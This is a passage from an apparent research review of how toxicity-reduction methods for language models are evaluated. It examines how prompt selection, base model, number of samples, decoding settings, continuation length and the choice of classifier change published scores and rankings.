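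A sample of 1,000 prompts is enough to detect large differences. DAPT's EMT in the same table is 0.099 below GPT-2's, which would be about ten standard errors even with only 1,000 prompts per model. But the small and large versions of DExperts differ by 0.012, which is about four standard errors with 10,000 prompts each and would be little more than one with 1,000. If two methods ran on the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt can reduce the noise further.

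The mix of prompts also varies between random draws, but very little. *Whispering Experts* draws 5,000 prompts from all of RTP. In a draw of that size, the share of toxic prompts is typically within 0.6 percentage points of 22%. By the formula above, a difference of 0.6 points changes GPT-2's EMT by about 0.001.

When a set differs systematically from the prompts a reader cares about, the error has a second part, called bias, that doesn't shrink as the set grows. Suppose a reader wants to know how GPT-2 behaves on non-toxic prompts. The average over all 99,016 prompts in RTP is 0.56, which misses the right answer by 0.05 with almost no noise. A random sample of 1,000 non-toxic prompts would typically miss it by 0.007, about one-seventh as much.

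Whether a prompt set is biased in this sense depends on the question. The whole of RTP would suit someone studying that particular mixture of prompts, and a set of toxic prompts would suit someone designing a filter for hostile users. But a set that researchers selected by looking at a model's output has a further problem, even when used for its intended purpose.

### Prompts chosen because models failed on them

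Gehman and colleagues collected 25 continuations of each prompt from each of five untreated models. To build the challenging subset, they kept only the prompts for which every model had at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more, about 1.2% of RTP. GPT-2 was one of the five models, so on those original continuations its TP in the subset is exactly 1 and its EMT is at least 0.9. These figures follow from the selection rule and add no new information about GPT-2.

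A prompt can pass such a test because it reliably draws out toxic text, or because the models happened to produce some on that occasion. Let p be the chance that a single continuation scores 0.9 or more. The chance that a model produces at least one in 25 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. If all five models have the same p and their results are independent, the chance that the prompt enters the subset is the fifth power of that number:

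| Chance per continuation (p) | One model fails at least once in 25 | All five models do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 1% |
| 4% | 64% | 11% |
| 10% | 93% | 69% |

Requiring five failures instead of one is a strength of the subset because it removes most of the low-risk prompts. But some remain, and RTP may contain many more low-risk prompts than high-risk ones. For a prompt with p = 4% that did get in, the original 25 continuations from GPT-2 must include at least one scoring 0.9 or above, but a fresh set of 25 from the same model has only a 64% chance of including one. Averaged over the subset, GPT-2 should therefore look less toxic the second time, which is an example of regression to the mean. The effect on TP should be smaller, because TP counts any score of 0.5 or more.

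If a researcher used GPT-2's original continuations as the baseline and then generated new text with a detoxification method, toxicity would appear to fall even if the method did nothing. Park and Rudzicz avoided this by sampling from untreated GPT-2 again, with one continuation per prompt, and it wrote toxic text for 38.9% of the prompts. The size of the regression can't be calculated from this figure, because the original TP of 1 comes from 25 continuations per prompt. But it does show how different a resampled baseline can look on a set of prompts where the model had "always" failed.

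Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a clearer example. To test whether DExperts could change the sentiment of a text, they sorted prompts by what GPT-2 tended to write after them. In their table, GPT-2 produces positive text 0.00% of the time after negative prompts, 99.08% after positive prompts, and 50.02% after neutral prompts. A rate of 0.00% means that fewer than one continuation in 20,000 was positive. Fresh samples would probably not be so uniform, so GPT-2's row most likely comes from the same continuations that Liu and colleagues used to sort the prompts.

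If so, a little of every method's success on negative prompts is regression to the mean. This hardly matters for the full DExperts, whose large version makes 36.42% of the continuations positive. It could matter for the version that has only an anti-expert, which makes 4.43% positive, because nobody knows how far above zero plain GPT-2 would score on a second attempt.

Fresh samples remove the regression problem, but the choice of prompts still reflects the five models that Gehman and colleagues used. They kept a prompt only if all five models produced toxic text from it, so the subset is missing prompts on which only a newer model would do so. This should make newer models look somewhat better in comparison with the original five, though it is hard to say how much. Singh and colleagues ran four untreated models on the challenging prompts and scored the output with Detoxify, an open-source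 toxicity classifier. GPT-2 Medium averaged 54.3%, GPT-J-6B 50.9%, Mistral-7B 50.4%, and a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B 39.3%. GPT-2 has the highest score, as expected, but the first three are close together, so many of the prompts evidently also elicit toxic text from models that were not used to select them.

When two methods use the same base model and fresh samples, the selection of prompts doesn't obviously favour either method, but it can exaggerate the benefit of both. If the base model's output nearly always has room for improvement on those prompts, a method has many chances to help and few to do harm. A test on ordinary prompts would be more likely to show if a method occasionally makes harmless text worse.

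Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts on which their detoxified models had failed as well. Ranking the methods on those prompts with the original samples would be pointless, because every method used to select them would have a TP of 1.

The challenging subset is still useful because it gives researchers many toxic continuations for little computing time. Suppose a model writes toxic text after 2% of ordinary prompts and a method halves that rate. With 1,199 prompts and one continuation each, the count falls from about 24 to 12, a difference of only two standard errors. On the challenging prompts, halving the rate that Park and Rudzicz measured would reduce the count from 466 to 233, a difference of nearly eleven standard errors. The subset is therefore an efficient way to test whether a method has any effect, but developers can't tell from the resulting percentage how often users will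 see toxic text.

### What the challenging prompts do not explain

Prompt sets differ so much that readers can attribute too much of a score difference to them. For example, DAPT did poorly when Schick and colleagues tested it on the challenging subset, and one explanation may be that it fails on difficult prompts. Park and Rudzicz help check this explanation because they also tested DAPT on the challenging subset, using GPT-2 Small and stricter training text.

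Park and Rudzicz took a third of the OpenWebText Corpus and trained one model on its least toxic 2% of documents and another on its least toxic 5%. The first lowered the toxic share from 38.9% to 16.5%, a reduction of 58%, and the second lowered it to 11.2%, a reduction of 71%. In the test by Schick and colleagues, the reduction was 16%. DAPT can evidently work well on challenging prompts, so its weakness in that test must come mainly from something other than the prompts. Park and Rudzicz didn't test a word filter, so we can't tell from their results whether one would beat DAPT under their conditions.

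The 5% corpus gave a better result than the 2% corpus, even though its text is more toxic on average. It is also about two and a half times as large, which suggests that the amount of training text matters as well as its cleanliness. Schick and colleagues had used only 10,000 documents.

Schick and colleagues reported that self-debiasing cut the share of toxic outputs by more than half on 100 of the challenging prompts. In Park and Rudzicz's test, it lowered the share only from 38.9% to 31.7%, a reduction of 19%, and DAPT did far better. Both papers took their prompts from the same subset and used the same type of classifier, so matching the prompts is not enough to make results agree.

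Researchers should also keep the prompts used to build a method separate from those used to test it. Singh and colleagues generated text from 2,000 RTP prompts with toxicity above 0.5 and used it to find directions in a model's activations that lead to toxic words. Their method then removes part of each activation along those directions. They don't mention excluding the challenging prompts they later used for testing. Since many challenging prompts are toxic, the two sets may overlap. If the 2,000 were a random draw from the toxic class and every challenging prompt were in that class, about 110 of the 1,199 challenging prompts would appear in both sets. That overlap probably wouldn't explain a large improvement, such as the fall from 50.4% to 31.4% on Mistral-7B, but it could affect a narrow win over a competitor that had not used those prompts.

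### Two prompt sets in one paper

The 2026 results from Duan and colleagues show how changing the prompts can affect the score when the other conditions stay the same. They tested each method on the challenging subset and on their selection from PolygloToxicityPrompts. In both tests, they used the same base models, generated ten tokens, and averaged the Detoxify scores.

Their table includes three methods that change a model's parameters. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. ProFS identifies directions associated with toxicity in each layer of the network and removes them from the weights. GLOSS, which Duan and colleagues propose, combines such directions from many layers into one set and removes that set from every layer it edits.

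| Base model | Prompts | Untreated | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RTP, challenging | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-8B | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.614 | 0.376 | 0.388 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RTP, challenging | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.643 | 0.293 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-14B | RTP, challenging | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
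| Qwen3-14B | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.552 | 0.372 | 0.273 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RTP, challenging | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.231 | 0.228 |
| Gemma 2 9B | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 0.459 | 0.256 | 0.268 | 0.215 |

DPO and ProFS swap ranks on three of the four base models, but some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. Scores between 0 and 1 that average about 0.38 can't have a standard deviation above 0.49, so with 1,500 prompts the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.018 at most. DPO's lead of 0.012 over ProFS on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B could easily be noise, and so could its lead of 0.021 on Llama 3.1 8B.

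The changes in gap size are harder to dismiss. On Qwen3-8B, ProFS leads by 0.075 with RTP prompts and has no lead with the other set. On Llama 3.1 8B, it has no lead with RTP prompts and leads by 0.110 with the other set. A paper that used only one set could have reported a clear win for ProFS on one model and no lead on the other, and the choice of set would have determined which model showed the win.

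GLOSS has the lowest score in every row of this extract, so its advantage over DPO and ProFS doesn't depend on which prompt set Duan and colleagues chose, but the size of its benefit does. On Qwen3-8B, GLOSS reduces toxicity by 44% with RTP prompts and by 78% with the other set. Self-Examination, which leaves the parameters unchanged and has the model check its output and try again if the text seems harmful, has scores close to those of GLOSS. It scores lower than GLOSS on Qwen3-8B with RTP prompts (0.243 against 0.253) and on Qwen3-14B with the other set (0.225 against 0.242), and higher in the remaining six cases.

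The choice of prompts even changes how the four untreated models rank on toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B is the second least toxic with RTP prompts but the most toxic with PolygloToxicityPrompts, while Qwen3-14B goes from most toxic to second least toxic.

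## How much does the base model change the score?

The base model affects a detoxification score in two ways. Models differ in how toxic they are before treatment, which readers can see if a paper reports the untreated model's score. The same method may also remove more toxicity from one model than from another, which readers can see only if someone has run the method on several models.

### Untreated models

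The table gives the full scores of the five untreated models that Gehman and colleagues ran on RTP, with CTRL's two settings counted separately.

| Model | Parameters | EMT, non-toxic prompts | EMT, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117M | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
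| CTRL (web) | 1.6B | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 1.6B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Changing the model while keeping the same type of prompt shifts EMT by at most 0.09, less than half the effect of switching from non-toxic to toxic prompts. But the differences are still large enough to mislead. Untreated CTRL with its Wikipedia code has a TP of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, almost the same as GPT-2 with a word filter (0.43).

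Model size explains little of the spread, since GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small but nearly the same scores. Gehman and colleagues pointed to the training text instead. GPT-1 was trained on a collection of books in which they found high levels of toxicity.

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of size from that of training text by comparing five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, trained on the same English corpus. Over all RTP prompts, the smallest model had an EMT of 0.56 and the other four had 0.57. TP was between 57% and 59%. The models were almost equally toxic, even though their average accuracy on nine language tasks rose from 46.7% to 64.6%.

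Scores can differ much more when the comparison includes a recent model. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) sampled 25 continuations of each challenging prompt and measured an EMT of 0.912 for GPT-2 Large and 0.589 for Qwen3-4B. The 0.32 gap is more than three times the spread among the five older models.

In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, Qwen3-4B was the least toxic of four models on the challenging prompts. Duan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the same prompts, and it was the most toxic of six, with an average score of 0.471. An ambiguous name may explain part of the gap. Alibaba calls its pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base and uses Qwen3-4B for a version trained further as a chat assistant. Saglam and Kalogerias describe their models as pretrained and without safety training, but they write the name without "Base", and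 a label such as "Qwen3-4B" may not be enough to identify the base model. The two tests also use different classifiers and continuation lengths, which could contribute to the gap.

### The same training has less effect on larger models

Wang and colleagues also detoxified all five of their models using two methods. DAPT used about 150,000 low-toxicity web documents. In SGEAT, their own method, the model generates its own training text. They prompt the model with openings that tend to lead to harmless text, collect about 100,000 documents, discard the half that Perspective scores as more toxic, and train the model on the rest. The table gives EMT and TP over all RTP prompts.

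| Parameters | Untreated | DAPT | SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 0.56 / 57% | 0.44 / 37% | 0.39 / 30% |
| 357M | 0.57 / 58% | 0.47 / 43% | 0.42 / 36% |
| 1.3B | 0.57 / 59% | 0.47 / 43% | 0.43 / 37% |
| 8.3B | 0.57 / 59% | 0.48 / 45% | 0.44 / 38% |
| 530B | 0.57 / 59% | 0.50 / 49% | 0.46 / 43% |

DAPT lowers TP by 20 percentage points on the smallest model and 10 on the largest, while SGEAT lowers it by 27 and 16. SGEAT beats DAPT by six or seven points at every size, so the ranking doesn't depend on the base model here. But a reader who compared DAPT's score on the smallest model (37%) in one paper with SGEAT's score on the largest (43%) in another would wrongly conclude that DAPT works better.

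The team also had annotators rate 5,700 continuations from 19 treated and untreated models. The models' average human ratings followed the same pattern, correlating with their Perspective scores at 0.97.

Part of the size effect comes from using the same training recipe for every model size. When Wang and colleagues doubled the SGEAT training text for the largest model, its TP fell from 43% to 41%. Training for five passes over the original text instead of three lowered TP to 39%, but also reduced accuracy on the language tasks from 62.6% to 58.8%. Neither change brought the largest model's TP close to the smallest model's 30%.

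Model size may partly explain why DAPT lowered GPT-2 Small's TP on non-toxic prompts by 52% in 2020 but lowered GPT-2 Large's by only 31% in 2021. On the same class of prompts, Wang and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 42% for the 126-million-parameter model and of 33% and 35% for the next two sizes, one smaller and one larger than GPT-2 Large. If GPT-2 behaves similarly, size accounts for less than half of the 21-point difference.

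DAPT did worse than a word filter when Schick and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. But on Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, DAPT lowered TP from 59% to 43%, while banning a list of words lowered it only to 56%. Because the two models are close in size, a larger base model is unlikely to explain the reversal by itself.

### DExperts works similarly on three base models

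Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-2 Large and to GPT-3 Ada, a small version of GPT-3. For GPT-3 Ada, OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, so they could adjust only those. Wang and colleagues later ran DExperts on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, with an expert and an anti-expert they had trained on web documents instead of comments. All the scores below are for non-toxic prompts.

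| Base model | EMT, untreated | EMT, DExperts | TP, untreated | TP, DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.314 | 0.520 | 0.128 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.525 | 0.293 | 0.515 | 0.111 |
| 1.3B model | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

DExperts lowers TP by 75% to 78% on all three. One reason may be that the correction it adds to each token's score, α(z⁺ − z⁻), comes entirely from the expert and anti-expert, so changing the base model doesn't change the correction. The three models also started at almost the same toxicity, which makes this an easy test of whether the reduction holds across base models. The toxicity columns don't show task accuracy. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, DExperts lowered average task accuracy from 54.3% to 46.2%, slightly below that of the untreated 126-million-parameter model.

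The correction only makes sense if the base model and the experts share a token vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 share one, but newer model families generally have their own, so DExperts needs new experts for them. The base model can therefore determine which methods a table includes. Saglam and Kalogerias compared their method with six rivals on GPT-2 Large but with only two on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They left out the other four, including DExperts, GeDi and DeStein, as too closely tied to GPT-2, although DeStein's developers had tested it on several model families.

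### ProFS on nine base models

The effect of ProFS, which removes toxic directions from a model's weights, varies much more. Duan and colleagues tested it on six models, and Singh and colleagues tested it on four under its other name, DeTox. Both teams used the challenging prompts and Detoxify, but their continuations differed in length.

| Base model | Tokens generated | Untreated | ProFS | Reduction |
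|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 20 | 0.543 | 0.245 | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 10 | 0.469 | 0.227 | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 0.424 | 0.231 | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10 | 0.471 | 0.277 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 0.504 | 0.348 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.427 | 0.296 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10 | 0.452 | 0.317 | 30% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 20 | 0.393 | 0.287 | 27% |
| GPT-J-6B | 20 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 17% |
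| GPT-J-6B | 10 | 0.453 | 0.374 | 17% |

GPT-J-6B is the only model in both tests. Its raw scores differ between the papers, but ProFS reduces them by 17% in each. This suggests that the low figure reflects how ProFS works on GPT-J-6B rather than something peculiar to one team's test.

Across the other models, the reduction doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size or starting toxicity. Within the Qwen3 family, it goes from 41% to 30% to 52% as the models get larger, so the pattern Wang and colleagues found for further training doesn't hold for this kind of editing. Tuning may contribute to the variation, because Duan and colleagues chose the number of directions and the layers to edit separately for each model and may have found better settings for some than for others. Their own method, GLOSS, varies less on the same prompts, with reductions between 38% and 54%.

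A model's training text may also affect how well detoxification works on it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tests this with models whose training text contained increasing shares of posts from 4chan, a web forum notorious for abuse. The paper argues that a model with more exposure to toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes it easier to steer away from toxic output. If so, a model that starts out more toxic may also improve more.

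### Rankings that change with the base model

Singh and colleagues compared ProFS with their own subspace method and with EigenShift, which edits components of a model's output layer. The table gives average toxicity in percent.

| Base model | Untreated | Subspace method | ProFS | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 39.3 | 25.9 | 28.7 | 24.6 |
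| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 | 53.9 | 24.5 | 54.9 |

The three methods rank in a different order on every base model. Some of the gaps are small enough that they could be chance, because with about 1,200 prompts the difference between two methods has a standard error of up to two points. But the subspace method beats ProFS by six points on GPT-J-6B and loses to it by 29 on GPT-2 Medium, a reversal far too large to be chance.

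Singh and colleagues suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for effective control of this kind. That can't be the whole explanation, since ProFS more than halves toxicity on the same small model. The settings of the subspace method offer a simpler one. The method finds 1,024 directions in the model's last hidden state (the list of numbers from which it computes the next token's probabilities) and replaces the hidden state h with

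h′ = h − βPh

where Ph is the part of h that lies along those directions and β is the share of it to remove. The hidden states of Mistral-7B and GPT-J-6B have 4,096 dimensions, so the method alters a quarter of the space. GPT-2 Medium has only 1,024 dimensions. If Singh and colleagues kept the number of directions fixed, as they say they did, the directions can cover the entire space, in which case Ph equals h. They also set β to only 0.1 for GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the others. The formula then becomes h′ = 0.9h, which shrinks everything equally and removes nothing specific to toxicity. The near-zero result may therefore say little about small models in general.

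In the tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, the order of the methods stays the same but the margins change. Their method, TIDE, makes small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt until the continuation scores below 0.5 on Perspective. RAD uses a separate reward model to make toxic tokens less likely, and SASA does the same with a toxic subspace that it finds in the base model. These are the EMTs on the challenging prompts, with RAD and SASA at the same strength setting on both models:

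| Method | GPT-2 Large | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.589 |
| SASA | 0.448 | 0.558 |
| RAD | 0.366 | 0.481 |
| TIDE | 0.324 | 0.233 |

RAD lowers EMT by 60% on GPT-2 Large but by only 18% on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's EMT is 0.32 lower than GPT-2 Large's without RAD and 0.12 higher with it. TIDE has an advantage in this table because it optimises the same Perspective score used to evaluate it. A check with Detoxify, on separate continuations sampled at low temperature, avoids that problem. In that check, at roughly equal perplexity, TIDE led RAD by 0.146 on Qwen3-4B but by only 0.007 on GPT-2 Large. Testing only GPT-2 Large would have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

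Side effects can also depend on the base model. *GAPS* (2026) adds a new component to existing steering methods and compares them at equal toxicity. On Gemma-3 4B, the versions with this component kept clearly more of the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On Qwen-3 1.7B, all methods performed about equally over most of the range.

### Instruction-tuned models

Most tables of detoxification results use pretrained models, but the models people talk to have also been trained to follow instructions. This instruction tuning usually makes a model less toxic, as it did in Singh and colleagues' test of Mistral 7B. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and finds that toxicity fell by more than 30% in some cases but did not disappear.

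Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested detoxification on four instruction-tuned models. In their method, SRD, a model lists words that tend to appear in its own toxic output. Whenever it writes a listed word, it checks the text and rewrites it if necessary. The researchers then use DPO to train the model to prefer the rewritten versions. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with human-written neutral versions, and on DetoxLLM, a similar dataset that ChatGPT helped produce. The test used 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech written by a language model. The table gives the share of toxic outputs.

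| Base model | Untreated | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The ranking of the methods is nearly the same across base models. SRD comes first on all four, and the other two methods swap places only on Llama 3.2 3B, where they differ by 0.9 points, about one standard error. However, SRD has the advantage of being trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

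The size of the effect varies far more. ParaDetox removes 52% of toxic outputs from Llama 3.2 3B but only 9% from Qwen2.5 7B. Comparing scores from different rows can therefore reverse the ranking. For example, ParaDetox on Llama 3.2 3B (16.3%) looks better than SRD on Llama 3.1 8B (20.0%).

The paper doesn't show how SRD would work on pretrained models. It compares a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version only on recognising toxic text, not on producing it. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of harmless sentences as toxic, while the instruction-tuned version flagged 1%. SRD relies on the model's own classification of text as toxic or harmless, so Zhang and colleagues used only models that could tell the two apart.

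### The floor effect

If a base model produces very little toxic text, even large differences between methods are hard to measure. This is called a floor effect, because toxicity can't fall below zero. Suppose one method removes half of all toxic outputs and another removes 70%. On a model that writes toxic text for 40% of prompts, the methods reduce that rate to 20% and 12%. On a model that starts at 1%, they reduce it to 0.5% and 0.3%. With one continuation per prompt, it would take about 170 prompts per method to make the first gap twice its standard error, and about 8,000 to do the same for the second.

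The same model can be close to the lowest possible toxicity rate on one set of prompts and far above it on another. Untreated Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was toxic on 33.7% of the ToxiGen prompts but only 9.2% of a set from ParaDetox. On the ParaDetox prompts, SRD lowered the rate to 6.4% and COUNT to 6.6%. With about 4,000 test prompts, the gap between the two methods is roughly half a standard error, so these results don't show which is better.

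Pretrained models can also score at or near zero toxicity if the prompts are mild enough. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) tests a steering method on comments from a Jigsaw dataset. Toxicity falls from 8.42% to 0.06% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 3.44% to 0.00% on Gemma-2-9B. The method clearly works in this test, but even a better method could not improve on the Gemma-2-9B score.

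Average scores have a less obvious floor because classifiers score even harmless text above zero. Saglam and Kalogerias also tested Qwen3-4B on AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions meant to provoke harmful answers. The untreated model's average maximum toxicity was 0.098, although only 1.6% of the questions, about 22, led to any output that scored as toxic. Most of the 0.098 must therefore come from low scores on harmless text, which a detoxification method does not need to lower.

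Ranking methods by toxicity alone can favor those that damage the text. In the AttaQ test, RAD at its highest strength had the lowest average toxicity, 0.040, but it raised perplexity from 2.46 to 13.22. TIDE scored 0.076 with almost no change in perplexity, and none of its outputs counted as toxic.

Researchers can keep scores above the floor by choosing harder prompts, as Saglam and Kalogerias did when they restricted their RTP test to the challenging subset. With chat models, they can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses about 1,200 toxic RTP prompts with three kinds of system prompt, which ask the model to continue the text, to write toxic content, or to avoid it. An instruction to write toxic content can produce enough toxic text to separate two models, but a low score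 then shows that a model refuses a harmful instruction, not that it rarely produces toxic text by accident. Anyone who compares chat models across papers therefore needs to know the system prompt as well as the model's name.

Dividing each score by the untreated model's score can correct for different starting points, but not for a method that works better on one model than on another. ProFS reduces toxicity by 55% on GPT-2 Medium and 17% on GPT-J-6B, even though the untreated models' toxicity scores differ by only 0.03.

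## What else differs between papers: samples, decoding and toxicity classifier?

Two tests that use the same base model and prompts can still produce scores that aren't comparable, because they may differ in the number of samples per prompt (k), decoding settings, metric or classifier. The classifier is the hardest of these to hold constant, because Jigsaw has repeatedly retrained its Perspective classifier, often without telling users.

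### The number of continuations

EMT and TP rise with k, the number of samples per prompt, even for the same model, because each extra sample is another chance of toxic text. Gehman and colleagues measured this effect in unprompted text. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 in groups of 25 texts and 0.65 in groups of 100. With 1,000 texts, most of the five models they tested exceeded 0.9.

The replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* sampled only one continuation per prompt. It used GPT-2 Small with the nucleus sampling and 20-token limit of the 2020 test, and 4.2% of the continuations scored as toxic. The 2020 TP for the same model on non-toxic prompts was 48%. Both figures can be right, because sampling 25 continuations per prompt would give a TP of 66% if each continuation had a 4.2% risk of being toxic. The real TP should be lower because risk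 varies between prompts, and several toxic continuations of one risky prompt count only once. The classifier also changed between the two studies, so the figures wouldn't agree exactly even after adjusting for the number of continuations.

The replication also found that DExperts made 100% of outputs safe. In the original test by Liu and colleagues, the large version of DExperts had a TP of 0.128 over 25 continuations, which is compatible with a risk as low as 0.55% per continuation. At that risk, a test of 200 prompts with one continuation each would produce no toxic text about a third of the time. A perfect score at k = 1 is therefore weak evidence that a method has eliminated toxicity.

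The number of continuations per prompt, k, also affects the best-known ranking from 2020, in which PPLM beat DAPT. The caption gives k as 25, but PPLM's scores use only 10 continuations per prompt because PPLM needed 14 seconds for each one, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

PPLM's TP on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, and it is possible to work out what range this implies at k = 25. For each prompt, let u be the probability that ten continuations all score below 0.5. TP at k = 10 is one minus the average of u, so the average of u is 0.83. If continuations are independent, the probability that 25 of them all score below 0.5 is u^2.5, because 25 is 2.5 times 10. Therefore

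TP at k = 25 is 1 − average(u^2.5)

Since u lies between 0 and 1, u^2.5 is never larger than u, so TP at k = 25 is at least 0.17. It would stay at 0.17 only if every prompt either always or never produced toxic text within ten attempts. For the upper limit, the function x^2.5 curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of u^2.5 is at least as large as the average of u raised to the power 2.5:

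TP at k = 25 ≤ 1 − 0.83^2.5 ≈ 0.37

PPLM would reach 0.37 if every prompt carried the same risk. DAPT scored 0.23, which is inside PPLM's range, so the published scores don't determine which method was better. The same is true on toxic prompts, where PPLM's range is 0.49 to 0.81 and DAPT scored 0.59. EMT equals the average of TP over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so the same argument applies to it. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM's EMT could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.62, a range that includes DAPT's score of 0.37.

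DAPT probably did better than PPLM on non-toxic prompts. PPLM would tie with DAPT at 0.23 only if its risk of toxicity were concentrated in a minority of prompts, for example if 24% of prompts had an 11% risk per continuation and the other 76% had none. The risk probably varies more gradually across real prompts, which would put PPLM above 0.23.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) then copied the PPLM row, without its k, into a table whose caption gives 25 continuations for every score. The paper used PPLM as the best earlier result and reported that its own strongest combination of methods had a TP 6 times lower on toxic prompts and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones. The error can only understate these reductions, since PPLM's TP would have been the same or higher with 25 continuations. But the paper's base model also differed from GPT-2, so the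 ratios don't isolate the effect of the methods.

### Decoding settings

Papers differ in how they pick tokens. Most rows in the 2020 table use nucleus sampling at 0.9, while *Whispering Experts* uses top-k sampling from 50 tokens. Schick and colleagues used beam search, which may have favoured the word filter in their test. Decoding also determines whether k continuations are k different texts.

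HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a broad benchmark from 2022, gives every model the same 1,000 RTP prompts and requests five continuations of each. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM's default requests set top-k to 1. A provider that follows this setting always picks the most likely next token, so all five continuations will probably be identical. HELM counts identical toxic texts once but still divides by five, so five copies of one toxic text give a toxic fraction of 0.2 instead of 1.

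This seems to have happened to models from Cohere, the company where Pozzobon and colleagues work. One of them, cohere_xlarge-20221108, has a TP of 0.108 on toxic prompts and a toxic fraction of 0.022, almost exactly one-fifth of the TP. Six of the eight Cohere models show this ratio to three decimal places, and no other company's model does. The ratio would also appear if exactly one of five different continuations was toxic whenever any was, but that is unlikely in six models. If the continuations were identical, the true toxic fraction of cohere_xlarge-20221108 is 0.108, slightly higher than the 0.105 of OpenAI's original GPT-3. HELM ranked the Cohere model 9th of 37 and GPT-3 34th.

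HELM's scores also can't be compared with those from 2020. GPT-3 has a TP of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts in the test by Gehman and colleagues and 0.117 in HELM. Sampling five continuations per prompt instead of 25 would lower TP from 0.50 to 0.13 if every prompt carried the same risk, and by less if the risk varied, so other differences must contribute. One is that RTP tests normally use Perspective's summary score for the whole text, while HELM uses its separate score for the first section.

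### Continuation length

Longer continuations might be expected to score higher, but Welbl and colleagues found the opposite on non-toxic prompts. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and compared it with versions trained only on documents below a given Perspective score. They also applied PPLM to the standard model. They ran the RTP test once with 20 tokens, and once with up to 100 tokens after cutting off any unfinished sentence at the end. These are the TPs on non-toxic prompts:

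| Method | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, complete sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Training text below 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Training text below 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

PPLM beats the milder training filter with 20 tokens but clearly loses to it with 100. EMT also reverses: PPLM scores 0.37 against the filter's 0.40 with 20 tokens, and 0.35 against 0.32 with 100. Welbl and colleagues ran PPLM on only 10,000 prompts, but a TP based on that many prompts has a standard error of about 0.005, so chance can't explain the reversal.

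The scores probably fell because fewer continuations ended in a word cut in half by the token limit. If a continuation stops after the first three letters of "assembly", the classifier may treat them as a swear word. A short fragment can also give the classifier too little context. Welbl and colleagues changed the length and the trimming together, so their results don't separate the two effects. Their results make it more plausible that a longer limit helped lower RELC's score from 0.133 to 0.050 between its two tests, although no model in their table, treated or untreated, had as large a proportional drop in EMT.

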